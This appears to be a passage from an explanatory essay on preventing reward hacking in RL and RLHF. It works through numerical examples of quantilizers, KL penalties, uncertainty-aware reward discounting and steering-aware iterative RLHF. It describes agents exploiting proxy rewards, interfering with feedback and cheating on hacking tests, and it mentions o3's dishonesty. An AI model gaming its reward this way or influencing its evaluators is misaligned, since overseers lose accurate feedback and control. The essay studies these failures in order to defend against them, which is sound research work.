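A correction can come too late even when the agent doesn't resist it. In the machine example, an owner who had written 9 for the worn state would see earnings fall to 2 on the second step and could correct the entry at once. But the machine would already be worn, with a value of 20 instead of 60. If a mechanic could restore it, the same mistake would do little harm.

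The dispute is therefore largely about whether people can notice a bad outcome and undo it, and whether the agent can stop them. Byrnes gives examples, not a proof, to support his claim that every available reward is dangerous, and he thinks some safe reward function probably exists. Silver and Sutton give only a sketch and don't explain how to keep the agent from influencing the feedback. Shortening the agent's horizon, as MONA does, would give it fewer opportunities to interfere, but Byrnes points out that this would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

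In the comments on Byrnes's post, a reader suggested that developers may have to solve reward gaming anyway to build highly capable systems. Byrnes answered that the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 was a minor training problem that companies would fix very soon without new ideas. AISI's 2026 results don't support this prediction, at least for hacking exercises. Either the ordinary cycle of training and correction is slower than he assumed, or developers lack a reliable way to detect cheating.

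### Stopping before the proxy fails

Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires either restricting the policies an agent can choose or limiting how far it optimises. In the example with tricks, a developer could stop at 30 responses, but that number is right only because one response in a thousand contains a trick. If one in a hundred did, the best number would be about ten. To find the stopping point, the developer must either estimate how often the proxy is wrong or check true quality independently to see when it starts to fall.

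RLHF usually includes a softer limit, a penalty for moving away from a reference model. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to

e^(r̂/β)

Suppose a trick occurs once in a thousand responses and scores 2 points more than every other response. Its share of responses rises to 0.7% when β is 1 and to 75% when β is 0.25. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes RLHF as this kind of reweighting and argues that it can amplify the error in a misaligned reward.

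Skalse and colleagues list the quantilizer as one alternative. It is an agent that picks at random from the best few per cent of ordinary options. If it picks from the top 1% of responses by proxy score, a tenth of that group are tricks and the average true quality is about 0.90, the same as when choosing the best of 100 responses. But the share of tricks stays at a tenth however many responses the quantilizer considers, while an agent that always takes the highest score picks a trick almost every time when it considers enough responses. The drawback is that the quantilizer gives up any good option that is too rare to make up much of the top 1%.

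### Discounting uncertain rewards

A designer could also reduce the influence of rewards that seem unreliable. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) does this using two kinds of disagreement. The first is among several value estimates that start from different random settings, which suggests that the agent has little experience of a state and action. The second is among the people who rate that state and action. The more disagreement there is, the less the reward counts. "Discounting" in the title refers to this reduction, not to the usual discounting of delayed rewards.

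Singha proves that the Bellman update with this filter still shrinks errors by a factor of γ, so the values converge. In tests on grid worlds, with three simulated annotators in place of people, the method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%. It also kept safety violations near zero when Singha added 10 to 30% noise to the ratings, while violations by the other methods rose almost in proportion to the noise.

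The method assumes that the reward is most likely to be wrong where the estimates or the raters disagree. This is reasonable for unfamiliar states and ambiguous questions, but it fails when everybody makes the same error. If the owner and all the foremen count items and overlook the defects, they will all write 9 for a worn machine. An agent with enough experience of worn machines will then have ten estimates that all equal 90. Because the estimates agree, the filter leaves the reward unchanged and the agent runs the machine.

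### Anticipating the next reward model

Developers often retrain the reward model during RLHF on people's judgements of the policy's latest responses. In the Atari experiments, this kind of retraining stopped failures from lasting. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that it can also make failures worse, because the policy's responses determine what the next reward model learns from. If most of those responses exploit a blind spot in the reward model, training on them may reinforce the error.

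Standard methods such as PPO ignore this influence and treat the current reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues describe the process as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds. They then calculate what a policy would maximise if it took the response into account:

r̂(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. I is the change in the reward model's parameters when y gets slightly more weight in the training data, and g is the direction of parameter change that raises the average reward of the policy's responses. The product of I and g is the steering term, which standard methods leave out.

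It isn't obvious that a policy should be more honest for considering how it affects its own judge. The explanation becomes clearer in a simplified version that looks only at how a response affects its own score. If U is the response's true worth, and the reward model learns by reducing its squared error, the term becomes

−(r̂ − U) × ‖∇r̂‖²

The last factor measures how strongly the model's parameters affect the score, and it is never negative. An overrated response therefore gets a penalty, because people's judgements will soon lower its score, while an underrated one gets a bonus.

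The designer doesn't know U, so Gauthier and colleagues also tried a version that adjusts each response's score by how much the reward model's score for it has changed. Suppose a response scored 8 before the latest retraining and 7.5 after it, while another scored 6 both times. If the change has a weight of 10, the first response's adjusted score is 7.5 + 10 × (−0.5) = 2.5. The second response's score stays at 6, so it ranks higher. The method assumes that a falling score is a sign of overrating and will keep falling.

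In a simulation with a known ideal, the standard policy moved towards the ideal and then drifted away, while a policy using the version of the correction that has access to U reached it. Further tests showed that the standard method fails mainly when the reward model is too small to represent what people want, and that a larger reward model can help a great deal. Updating can remove an error only if the reward model can represent the right answer, which may explain why retraining worked in some Atari games.

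The researchers also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, for 500 rounds. In each round, it wrote eight responses and learned from the one with the highest score. Another small language model's choices stood in for people's true preferences. Qwen3.5-9B then compared the trained models' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties |
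|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using true preferences, against standard RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Correction using score changes, against standard RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 |
| Correction using true preferences, against correction using score changes | 446 | 232 | 139 |

Excluding ties, the first version beat standard RLHF 63% of the time. But it used the true preferences when choosing among responses, and a designer with access to those preferences would have little need for a reward model. The version a designer could use won 55% of the time excluding ties. Across all questions, it won 30% and standard RLHF won 25%. Gauthier and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept.

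Both versions also depend on the judgements used for retraining. If those judgements are first impressions, like the shoppers' early ratings, U also represents first impressions, and the correction would favour responses that customers overrate.

### Keeping preferences out of training

Gans considers a different arrangement, in which a program learns only to predict and people apply their preferences afterwards. Suppose it estimates the chance that a machine is about to fail. If an unnecessary repair costs 1 and a missed failure costs 4, the owner should repair whenever the chance is at least

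1/(1 + 4) = 20%

If a missed failure costs 9 instead, the designer can change the threshold to 10% without retraining the program. If the designer had built the original costs into the training, the program might have learned to ignore differences that matter only at the new threshold. Gans proves that leaving the costs out of training is at least as good for every decision the predictions might be used for, provided that the predictions are about whether something happens and that the way programs learn meets certain conditions.

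This makes a wrong weight easy to correct, but the owner still has to know the costs and apply the threshold correctly. Gans shows that building preferences into training can be better when people find detailed predictions hard to use. The arrangement also suits a single decision better than a long task. An agent that acts thousands of times can't wait for its owner to weigh each prediction, so someone has to set the weights in advance, and any error in them becomes an error in the reward.
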